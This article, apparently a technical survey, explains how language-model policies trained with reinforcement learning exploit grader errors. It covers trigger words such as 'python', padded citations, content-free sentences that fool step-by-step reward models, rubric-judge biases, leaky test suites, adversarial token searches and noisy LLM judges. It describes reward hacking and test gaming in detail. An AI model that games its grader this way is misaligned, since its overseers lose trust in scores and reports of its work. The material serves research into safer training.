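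Learning plateaued when the grader wrongly accepted answers because they opened with "Certainly" or were approximately right. With the tolerant grader, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. After that, nearly every answer scored 1, so the advantages were zero and the arithmetic stopped improving. A policy that opens with "Certainly!" can still do the sum correctly, but doing so no longer raises its reward.

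With "python", the policy unlearned the task. It replaced its normal solutions with Python-like code, which nothing executed, followed by an invented output. For the sum above, one such answer was −33.054 instead of 79.637. By rewarding the word, the grader reinforced this whole way of answering, which was nearly always wrong.

### Why J does not predict the collapse

The "python" grader never rejects a correct answer, so b is zero and J equals 1 − a, which can't be negative. If the grader's errors were random, the worst possible outcome would be no improvement. But Qwen's accuracy fell from 20.6% to 0.6%. The formula for J assumes that all wrong answers have the same chance of being accepted. Here, the grader accepts every wrong answer that contains "python" and rejects every one that doesn't, and the policy controls whether it writes the word.

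*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses graders of this type, which are fixed and accept all correct outputs but also some wrong ones. If the grader accepts a share p of outputs, and a share q of those accepted are wrong, the average reward is p but the share of correct outputs is p(1 − q). When p rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and q rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the average reward rises but the share of correct outputs falls from 0.40 to 0.36.

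They also derive when q grows. Let g, h and n be the gradients of the log-probability of writing a correct output, an accepted wrong output and a rejected output. For very small, exact updates, q grows if and only if

(h − g) · (g − n) + q |h − g|² > 0

The second term is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the accepted outputs, so if the gradients stay the same, training favours them more strongly as that share grows. The first term can have either sign. It is positive if the weight changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct outputs, which can happen because the same weights produce all three kinds of output. If the first term is negative and large enough to outweigh the second, the share of accepted errors shrinks even though the grader accepts them every time.

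Training logs can't show which of these is happening. Moya and colleagues prove that the logged prompts, outputs and scores look the same whether the accepted outputs are right or wrong, so detecting the errors requires an independent check of correctness.

### Initial frequency and conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues looked for properties of a trigger that would predict the outcome. The initial frequency is how often the untrained policy produces the trigger. The *conditional advantage* measures how good the outputs containing the trigger really are. It is the average advantage of those outputs when an error-free grader scores each group. Suppose two of four answers are correct, so the true advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A phrase found in both correct answers and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of +0.33, and a phrase found only in a wrong answer has −1.

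They tested this on three-word phrases that OLMo wrote in 5% to 15% of its answers. They trained a separate model for each of 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and about as many with a negative one, each time with a grader that accepted every answer containing the phrase. Four examples show the pattern:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
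| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases that usually accompany correct work spread along with it, even when they start out rare, and lead to a plateau. For phrases that accompany poor work, the outcome depends on how common they are. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the model trained on it ended up repeating the prompt endlessly without answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and it died out. One likely reason is that an accepted error earns extra reward only to the extent that the policy's other answers score lower. If the policy learns arithmetic before the phrase spreads, most of its answers score 1 anyway, so the phrase adds little reward.

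The same grader error can therefore harm one policy and have no effect on another. When Egashira and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, the "python" error had no effect because the model never wrote the word during training.

However, a low initial frequency isn't a reliable defence. In experiments from Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Llama 3.2-1B wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden reward for using a particular word. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.81% of stories at the start and in half of them after 11 updates. "Midnight" started at 1.56% and took 18 updates to reach half, while "copper" started at 0.31% and took 45. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% after 100 updates. With 128 stories per update, a word with a frequency of 0.16% appears about once every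 five updates, and training can't reward it until it appears.

In that experiment the prompt set no other requirements, so little competed with the hidden reward. In other runs the model also had to follow visible writing rules while "silver" earned the hidden reward. The word took 38 updates to appear in half the outputs when the visible task was nearly impossible, and 77 when the model could steadily improve at it. This may explain why "let me verify" disappeared in the arithmetic runs, where the policy had a lot of room to improve at the task itself.

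### A repeatable error that the policy cannot exploit

The errors that caused plateaus and collapse were repeatable, but a repeatable error is not always exploitable. For example, a grader could put the exact text of each output through a scrambling function, like those used to store passwords. The function always turns the same text into the same number, but changing a single comma produces an unrelated number. The grader could then accept any output whose number falls in the lowest fifth of the range, even if the output is wrong.

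This grader is perfectly repeatable, and its errors are systematic by Egashira and colleagues' definition because they depend on the output. But a policy that writes long answers rarely produces the same text twice. If it learns to imitate a wrong answer that the grader accepted, it will write similar answers in different words, and the grader will accept about a fifth of them, the same share as for any other wrong answers. No phrase, format or method makes a wrong answer more likely to pass. For this policy, the grader therefore behaves almost exactly like one with 20% random false positives.

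The errors cancel more completely when the policy spreads its probability over more outputs. Because the errors are fixed, grading the same texts again would not remove the error that remains in the expected gradient. Its size is roughly proportional to the square root of Σ π(y)², where the sum is the chance that two sampled outputs are identical. The square root is 0.001 for a million equally likely outputs and 0.71 for two. If the whole output is "yes" or "no", the scrambled grader may accept the wrong word every time, and the policy can learn to give it. The same could happen late in training if the policy has settled on a few fixed texts.

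A policy therefore learns to exploit an error only if the error is tied to a feature that recurs across many outputs and that the policy can learn to produce. Egashira and colleagues tested a grader that accepted every answer whose length fell within a certain interval. This error only partly meets the condition, because length recurs but a policy that writes one token at a time can't easily aim for a narrow range. In most settings the false-positive rate stayed below 30% and training was only slower. With wider intervals the false-positive rate rose to around 50% and accuracy levelled off. The worst interval was around 300, close to the average length that answers reached under an error-free grader, so training was already moving the policy towards it.

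By contrast, a policy can learn to exploit errors that it reaches easily. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. They could compute exactly which facts had mattered. One flawed grader checked only whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize extra facts. The policy learned to cite increasingly many. Its score from the flawed grader reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact grader raised the true score to 0.871 on average. Random mistakes in recording which facts the model had cited only weakened the learning signal.

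Natural errors in a test suite can also recur without becoming more frequent. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tracked the wrong programs that a weak suite accepted during training. Their share did not grow in any of the three families of experiments, and it fell in one. Nearly half of the mistaken reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that the researchers could identify in advance. If each task's tests miss a different bug, no single habit will get undeserved reward on every task.

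A learned reward model probably makes errors of both sorts. The rounding differences described earlier resemble the scrambled grader, because they depend on the exact text in a way that no policy is likely to learn. The model's learned preferences are more dangerous, because texts that share a phrase, a tone or a layout tend to have similar hidden states and therefore similar scores. If the model overrates one confident closing line, it will probably overrate many others, and a policy can learn to write them.

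## What happens when a policy is trained against a grader that never changes

If a frozen reward model keeps making the same mistakes, a policy that trains against it for long enough should score higher and higher while its answers get worse. Testing this requires a true reward to compare with the training score, but people can't score every output of a long run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people.

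### Reward models graded by a larger reward model

The researchers used a "gold" model with six billion parameters, or learned weights, to score 100,000 pairs of answers, and always labeled the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, froze them and used them as graders. All the models were scalar, meaning they output a single number, so scoring involved no sampling. The labels also contained no random disagreement, so a small model's errors came from failing to learn the gold model's preferences.

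Gao and colleagues pushed towards high scores in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. For both, they measured the distance from the original policy with the *KL divergence*, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new outputs y, where π₀ is the original distribution and π the new one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

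best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and a larger β means the gains turn into losses sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at a distance of 2.7 with a gold score of 1.36, and returns to zero at a distance of 7.4. The small model's own score keeps climbing throughout, eventually in rough proportion to d. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

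Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to outputs unlike the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may give ever higher scores to ever longer answers. They inferred this cause from the shape of the curves and didn't test it separately. They also show that errors independent of quality wouldn't cause a fall. If a grader's score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, choosing high-scoring outputs selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. True quality would then rise half as fast as the score, but it would never fall.

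Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could be optimized further before its gold score fell. A larger policy didn't exploit the grader more, though the researchers tried only two sizes. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

The gold model is also a neural network, so these curves show how far a small model departs from a large one but don't measure how well either matches what people want. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites later work that found a similar rise and fall in policies trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

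### Reward models that score each step

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution rather than only the whole. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used two of them to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. They trained it with GRPO, and the only reward came from the process reward model. Both graders were frozen and produced scalar scores without sampling.

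Skywork-1.5B estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and its score for the last step was the reward. During training that score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but the share of correct answers peaked at 3% to 4%.

To see what had earned the higher scores, they collected the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 problems, which it had not trained on, and had another language model reword them without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the untrained policy and 0.641 for the trained one. Rewording the trained policy's solutions lowered their average to 0.472, removing 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

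The policy got almost every training problem wrong, so the other 57% is not a sign of better mathematics. The 43% is approximate because the comparison doesn't include reworded solutions from the untrained policy, which might also have lost some of their score. The problems were also so hard for this policy that it had little chance of earning reward by solving them.

The policy collapsed faster with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. This grader is designed to find the first wrong step, so the reward was the lowest step score. The reward reached its maximum within the first 100 updates, and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one opening sentence with no mathematics, which the grader scored highly because it contained no wrong step.

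### Judges that apply a rubric

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, such as mentioning a drug's main side effect. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. An LLM judge wrote an explanation and a verdict for each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met. The judge and the rubrics stayed the same throughout. The main text gives no sampling temperature for the judge, so it may not have given the same verdicts if it graded the same answer twice.

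One study compared training against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with training against a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 updates, it examined the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check, and counted a credit as wrong if three frontier models from different companies all rejected it. With the weak judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend.

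These are shares of new credits only, and they can rise without any exploitation. Suppose chance variation produces 20 wrong new credits in every period. If real improvement adds 30 correct ones early in training, 40% of the new credits are wrong. If it adds only 10 later, the share rises to 67%.

Other results make exploitation the more likely explanation. The weak judge's scores rose sharply while the reference models' scores levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with physician-written criteria, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 updates and fell to 0.277 by update 450, losing a quarter of its improvement. The policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

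The judges made a few recurring kinds of mistake, crediting answers that met only part of a criterion, never stated the required point, or made a related but different claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training.

A better judge can't correct errors in the rubric. On medical questions, the reference models chose the policy trained with the strong judge over the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric, but chose the untrained one on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, and very little was for penalising errors or padding. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much less concise.

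### Planted preferences and how soon policies find them

Researchers can't easily tell which of a judge's natural errors a policy has found, or when. So Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known preferences to a judge. The reward was an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature in the answer. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and both judges were copies of Qwen3.5-27B. The paper doesn't state whether the judges sampled their text.

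The researchers tried four features on two sets of prompts. They counted exploitation as starting at the first update where both the average bonus and the feature's frequency among top-scoring answers passed set thresholds. The table lists that update for each of the eight runs.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction-following prompts | Medical prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
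| A warm tone | not found during the run | 68 |
| Praise for its own answer | 478 | 460 |
| A fixed structure | 301 | not found during the run |

Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy missed two of the bonuses because it rarely wrote those features by chance. In the other six runs, exploitation mostly began earlier when the feature tended to accompany good answers. Self-praise was more common in poor answers at first, and the policy took longest to exploit it. This pattern resembles Egashira and colleagues' finding that phrases that accompany correct work can spread along with it.

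The bonus was large for a natural bias. When the researchers lowered it to 0.3 for particular words on medical prompts, exploitation began at update 133 instead of 91. Raising it to 1.0 moved the start to update 70. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict which of a judge's errors a policy will exploit. It considers how often the judge accepts a wrong answer with a given pattern and how often the policy writes that pattern. In 5 of its 12 main runs, the pattern the policy ended up exploiting ranked first on neither measure. In 6 further runs, each with two patterns planted at a low frequency, a combination of both measures identified the exploited pattern every time.

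Most of the patterns in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* come from a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, which is a counterexample to the idea that more repeatable graders are easier to exploit. In their training runs, a policy exploited a generative verifier, an LLM judge fine-tuned to check mathematical answers. Discriminative verifiers, which classify an answer without writing out an explanation, resisted simple patterns. As controls, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* uses the generative R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, which the policy had exploited, and the discriminative xVerify-0.5B-I, which the patterns almost never fooled. The comparison shows that a learned grader can give nearly fixed scores and still be hard to fool with simple tricks. It doesn't show that explanations make a judge weaker, because the two verifiers differ in many other ways.

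### Test suites that accept wrong programs

Test suites have gaps too, and a capable model can find many of them when asked. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) tested 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with tests. Rajan gave a language model each problem, its tests and the beginning of the correct fix, and asked it to write patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the correct fix on extra inputs, and counted a task as hackable if at least one patch behaved differently from the fix.

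With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) were hackable. An earlier version of the paper reported 28.6%, but on three of those tasks the only passing patches were the correct fix. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate was 57.8%, or 32.0% when the model couldn't see any of the fix. Some of these patches may be acceptable alternatives. If a patch counts as wrong only when it behaves differently from the correct fix on an input that the problem describes, the newer model's rates are 21.8% and 10.2%.

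Models that are simply trying to solve the problem seem to produce far fewer wrong patches that pass. Rajan also examined 873 solutions from a public training set containing only solutions that passed the tests. On inputs described in the problem, 19.4% behaved differently from the correct fix, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong. In a more recent set of rewarded solutions, the figure was 2.3%. The tests selected these solutions, but Rajan didn't train a policy against the tests.

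*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compares training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on short and long test suites, with five repeats of each. The short suites come from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and the long ones from an extended version with about 105 tests per problem. The short suites gave 8.37 percentage points more reward. After 400 updates, however, pass rates on new problems differed by only 0.20 points between the two versions of the model, and the data rule out a loss of more than about 0.75 points from training on the short suites.

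As before, wrong passes didn't become more common in new runs of 800 updates with two other models. The experiment was large enough to detect a rise of about 0.4 points per 100 updates for one model, but for the other it would probably have missed a rise of four points over the whole run.

In 12% to 14% of the groups in which at least one program passed the weak suite, every passing program failed the longer suite, so all of the positive advantage went to wrong code. On the most persistently misgraded task, the 55 passing programs that the researchers confirmed as wrong were all different, which suggests that the programs were not converging on a trick. Untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, so the weak suites seem to have accepted existing mistakes without causing new ones.

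### What differs when both graders repeat their mistakes

None of these studies compares a grader whose scores repeat with an otherwise identical one whose scores vary, so they can't show how much of the damage comes from repeatability. The MBPP suites accept the same wrong program every time, yet the policy didn't learn to exploit them. The policy's small size doesn't fully explain this, because Tiwari and colleagues trained one about as small, and it learned to exploit one of its graders in fewer than 100 updates. The kind of errors a grader makes may matter more than whether they repeat.

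A reward model can rank wrong answers. If it scores four wrong solutions 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.20, GRPO turns these scores into advantages of −1.13, −0.60, +0.20 and +1.53, so the policy moves towards whatever made the fourth solution score higher. Over later groups, the policy can approach an exploit in small steps. A pass-or-fail suite gives all four solutions 0, so the policy learns nothing until a wrong program happens to pass.

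Tiwari and colleagues searched for a sequence of 100 tokens that would raise Skywork-1.5B's scores for eight wrong solutions, and the average score rose from 0.237 to 0.954. Their search used the grader's gradients, which a policy doesn't have. But scores also stayed high for sequences close to the best one, so a policy wouldn't need to find that exact text.

This difference does not strictly separate networks from programs. A rubric adds up many pass-or-fail verdicts into a graded total, and some training systems base the reward on the share of tests that a program passes. Pass-or-fail scores are also vulnerable if the policy already writes the exploit occasionally, as in Prime Intellect's experiments with hidden words.

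A reward model also uses the same weights for every prompt, so an exploit can work on many of them. The 100 tokens that Tiwari and colleagues found also raised Skywork-1.5B's average score on eight new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. A similar search raised the average score of the 7-billion-parameter version of Skywork only from 0.320 to 0.377, and the Qwen grader's score fell. Yet the Qwen grader was the one that rewarded a sentence with no mathematics, so a model that resists one kind of search may still fail under reinforcement learning.

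The gaps in a test suite usually belong to one task. In the MBPP experiment, 46% of the rewarded programs were wrong on the tasks that the researchers had flagged as leaky before training, compared with 2% on the other tasks. Repairing the worst 18 of the 250 suites would have removed about half of the wrong passes. Rajan could also make local repairs. For 290 of 324 wrong patches in one training set, a language model wrote a new test that rejected the wrong patch and accepted the correct one. But changing a reward model's weights to lower one score would generally change its scores for other prompts too.

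When many tasks share a grading program, its errors can be exploitable across prompts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) studied simple checkers for mathematical answers, structured commands and code. One deliberately faulty checker accepted any answer that contained the right number anywhere in the text, a flaw that can be exploited on every question of that kind. When Ray repeatedly kept and altered the highest-scoring answer templates, the average reward for mathematics reached 0.97, but only 15% of the answers satisfied a stricter checker. These were toy experiments without a language model, but they show that the advantage of having errors confined to one task comes from writing tests for each task, not from using a program as the grader.

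Unlike a test suite, a reward model may also give higher scores to one style among equally good answers. Renaming the variables in a program doesn't normally change what it does, so the tests give the same result.

Tiwari and colleagues found that rewording ordinary solutions changed the larger Skywork model's scores by only −0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Rewording the trained policy's solutions lowered their scores by 0.169, though these were scored by the smaller Skywork model. A grader may therefore seem insensitive to style on ordinary text but not on text from a policy trained against it.

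Training also leads the policy to produce text unlike the grader's training examples. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a weak medical judge, the average answer became about four times as long. A learned grader has to extrapolate from its training examples to score such text, and Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward to errors in this extrapolation. A test suite doesn't extrapolate in this way, because it runs every program, however unusual, on the same inputs and compares the results with the expected ones.

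A test suite's gaps don't change, but a better programmer can exploit more of them. Rajan's newer attacker found wrong patches for more than twice as many tasks as the older one, on the same 49 tasks with the same tests and instructions. Those models were told to look for gaps, which a policy in training usually isn't. Mahmoud and colleagues saw about the same growth in wrong credits for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so greater ability doesn't always lead to more exploitation. But a low rate of wrong passes with one policy doesn't guarantee a low rate with a stronger one, even if the tests stay the same.

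## What random scores from a sampled judge remove

When a policy finds an exploit that earns a high score from a test suite or a frozen reward model, the exploit will nearly always earn that score again. An LLM judge that samples its text may accept an output the first time and reject it the second. This might make exploits harder to learn, but only if the randomness lowers the scores of exploits more than those of honest answers.

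### Where a judge's variation comes from

The probabilities from which software draws each token come from numbers called logits, one for every possible next token. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, apply the usual formula to a judge's verdict. If verdict i has logit aᵢ, then

P(verdict i) = e^(aᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(aⱼ/T)

where the *temperature* T is a setting that controls how much the draw favours the likeliest option. Suppose the logit for "accept" is one higher than the logit for "reject". The judge accepts with probability 0.73 at a temperature of 1, 0.88 at 0.5, and 0.99995 at 0.1. Temperature never changes which verdict is likelier, only how often the other one comes up. At temperature zero, the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest logit, which engineers call greedy decoding.

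The formula covers a single draw, but most judges write an explanation before the verdict, and each token of that explanation is another draw. If each of 200 tokens has a 0.1% chance of differing from the most likely choice, 18% of explanations will contain at least one such token, and the text after it may lead to a different verdict.

Li and colleagues ran two open models as judges ten times on each item, with and without written reasoning. The table shows how consistently the judges graded single answers to difficult exam questions, where 1 means full consistency.

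| Temperature | Qwen3-Next-80B, verdict only | Qwen3-Next-80B, reasoning first | Gemma 3 27B, verdict only | Gemma 3 27B, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 3.0 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

Reasoning lowered consistency even at a temperature of 0.01. Part of Qwen's drop may come from failed gradings, since its error rate rose from zero to 17% with reasoning at that temperature. Gemma's consistency also fell, even though its error rate stayed at zero.

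Temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same result every time either, because of the rounding differences described earlier. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested judges of answer safety and found that some changed their votes between runs at temperature zero, partly because of the software running the model. It argues that small rounding differences can change a vote only if the judge's logits for the two options are close.

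Sometimes nobody has set the judge's temperature to zero. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined an open-source safety evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute that called its judge without specifying a temperature, so the model provider silently used its default of 1.0. Some newer models no longer accept a temperature setting.

### How often judges disagree with themselves

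Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models as judges three times each, with identical prompts and a temperature of 0.6. They measured self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. When they chose the better of two conversations or called a tie, alpha was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, in the same order. Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of these comparisons.

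That figure gives a rough idea of how often a single verdict differs from the judge's usual one. If every comparison had two possible verdicts, the less common one would appear in about 15% of runs, according to the formula used earlier for three runs of a flaky test.

A sampled judge's verdicts vary mostly on close cases. Tamba found that verdicts on items near the boundary between pass and fail disagreed in up to about half of 20 runs at the default temperature. Greedy decoding reduced the problem, but the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed. Tamba chose those items because they were borderline, so the rate should be lower for an ordinary set of outputs.

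In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) had five commercial models score a company chatbot's answers ten times each for relevance, accuracy and completeness. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 removed almost all of the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores and much of it in those of two GPT-4o models. It made little difference to two Claude models, and Claude Haiku 4.5's completeness scores varied slightly more at 0. Lau also found that averages hid some of the variation at temperature 1, where Gemini's scores stayed the same on most questions but a few answers got a 1 for accuracy in some runs and a 0 in others.

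Lau found that temperature changed the spread of the scores but barely changed their averages. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of its scores for the same response rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1, but the correlation between the ranking by average score and the correct ranking stayed at about 0.88. Li and colleagues likewise found that agreement with human verdicts changed by at most 0.02 between temperatures of 0.01 and 1.

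These stable averages matter because the expected policy update depends mainly on a judge's mean score for each output. A judge that overrates confident closing lines at temperature 0 will probably also overrate them on average at temperature 1.

### What random verdicts do to an exploit's lead

Suppose honest attempts at a task succeed with probability q and the judge grades them correctly, but it always accepts a certain exploit. The exploit scores 1 on average and honest work scores q, so the exploit leads by 1 − q. Now let every verdict flip with probability e. The exploit's average falls to 1 − e. Honest work averages q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e, because the judge rejects some correct attempts and accepts some wrong ones. The exploit's lead becomes

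(1 − e) − [q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e] = (1 − 2e)(1 − q)

With q = 0.7 and e = 0.2, the exploit averages 0.80 and honest work 0.62, so the exploit's lead falls from 0.30 to 0.18. The exploit stays ahead as long as e is below one half.

Like the random errors described earlier, the flips also shrink the reward for being correct by the same factor, 1 − 2e, so the policy learns both the exploit and the task more slowly.

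Assuming a single flip rate for all outputs also overstates how much the judge's randomness reduces an exploit's lead. Real judges' scores vary most on borderline outputs, and an exploit that thoroughly fools a judge isn't borderline. If verdicts on honest attempts still flip 20% of the time but verdicts on the exploit flip only 2% of the time, the exploit averages 0.98 and honest work averages 0.62. The exploit's lead is then 0.36, compared with 0.30 without randomness.

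Randomness looks more useful if it affects only the exploit's score. Suppose the judge grades honest work correctly but accepts the exploit with probability p. Honest work, which is correct with probability q, then scores higher on average when q exceeds p. If q = 0.7, the exploit averages 0.1 more than honest work when p = 0.8 and 0.1 less when p = 0.6.

But q, the honest success rate, changes during training. If a policy starts with q = 0.2, an exploit with p = 0.5 yields more reward than honest attempts until q passes 0.5. A policy that adopts the exploit before then may stop attempting the task honestly, so that q never reaches that level. On tasks that are too hard for the policy, q may stay below p throughout training.

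Some exploits, such as a stock phrase at the start of an answer, can also be added to honest work. If a fraction q of the policy's answers are correct, and the judge accepts all of those but accepts wrong answers only when they have the phrase, with probability p, then adding the phrase raises the average score from q to q + (1 − q)p. Any p above zero therefore rewards the phrase. A lower p still helps, because it preserves more of the reward for being correct. Among answers with the phrase, a correct one scores 1 − p more on average than a wrong one, and this difference disappears at p = 1.

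### Triggers that pay only some of the time

In the arithmetic experiments described earlier, Egashira and colleagues trained policies with graders that accepted any answer containing a trigger. They repeated some of these runs with triggers that worked only 80% or 50% of the time. The word "python" had destroyed the policy's arithmetic when it always worked, but at 80% it caused only a long delay. Qwen3-1.7B started to collapse, began to recover after about 100 updates, and finished below the level it reached with an error-free grader. At 50%, neither policy exploited the word, and training was only slightly slower than normal.

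The triggers that had caused plateaus, such as "Certainly", also did less harm as they became less reliable. This fits the arithmetic for a phrase that can accompany honest work, since a lower p leaves more reward to gain from being correct.

The lower average reward alone could explain these results, because a trigger that works half the time earns half as much reward on average. The experiment changed unpredictability and average reward together, so it doesn't show whether unpredictable mistakes make a grader safer. To separate the two, researchers would need a grader that gives every wrong answer with the trigger a fixed score of 0.5, or one that always accepts the trigger on half of the prompts and never on the rest. Both would give the same scores every time and have the same average reward as the random version.

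There is some reason to think that a policy that has already adopted the trigger would recover more slowly with random scores than with fixed ones. Take a group of four answers, one correct and three wrong, where all the wrong ones contain the trigger. If each wrong answer always scores 0.8, the scores are 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. Training that divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, then gives the correct answer an advantage of +1.73 every time. If each wrong answer instead has an 80% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0, all four answers score 1 in 51% of such groups, and the policy learns nothing from them. Averaged over all possible results, the correct answer's advantage is only +0.33.

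### Changing the criteria at random

Randomizing the rubric comes closer to testing unpredictability while keeping the average score unchanged. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies against an LLM judge that applied a list of criteria, but left out a random part of each list at every update. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and a stock phrase satisfies one of them. With the full rubric, the phrase always adds 0.1 to the score. With a random five of the criteria, it adds 0.2 half the time and nothing otherwise, which is still 0.1 on average.

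GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, scored all outputs for the same prompt against the same reduced rubric, so their scores remained comparable. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policies on separate benchmarks without affecting training. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4.6's average score for an eight-billion-parameter policy between updates 400 and 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medical benchmark | Science benchmark |
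|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

On the science benchmark, all three runs peaked near update 200. By update 600, the score had fallen 21.5 points without dropout, 18.0 points with 30% dropout and 16.4 points with 50%. Randomly dropping criteria reduced the decline by about a quarter at most. In the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, dropping half of the criteria gave no benefit on the medical benchmark.

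This is better evidence than the "python" runs that randomness itself can help, but it doesn't show how. Yang and colleagues show that dropout only rescales the expected advantage before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. They suggest that the remaining effect comes from extra noise in the advantages of outputs that depend heavily on one criterion, but they call this an intuition they haven't established. The division might also change the average update.

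The method is less effective against an exploit that satisfies several criteria at once. If three differently worded criteria all require a well-organized answer, dropping each with a probability of one half removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which removes the whole requirement half the time. They report further gains on the benchmarks.

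A sampled judge draws a separate error for each output and usually applies the same criteria throughout, so the results with random rubrics don't show that sampling verdicts would have the same benefit.

### Averaging and voting over repeated verdicts

When a judge's scores are too noisy, people often have it grade each output several times. *Safer or Luckier?* recommends averaging repeated runs for judges that change their votes. In training, averaging doesn't change an exploit's mean reward. If the judge accepts an exploit 60% of the time, the average of five verdicts still has an expected value of 0.6, though it varies much less than a single verdict.

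A majority vote does change the mean payoff. With five independent verdicts, the chance that at least three accept is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

where p is the chance that one verdict accepts. This turns an acceptance rate of 0.6 into 0.68, and a rate of 0.3 into 0.16. With 25 verdicts, the rates become 0.85 and 0.02. Voting thus suppresses exploits that the judge usually rejects and strengthens those it usually accepts. As the number of votes grows, the sampled judge approaches a fixed function that accepts an output if p is above one half and rejects it if p is below.

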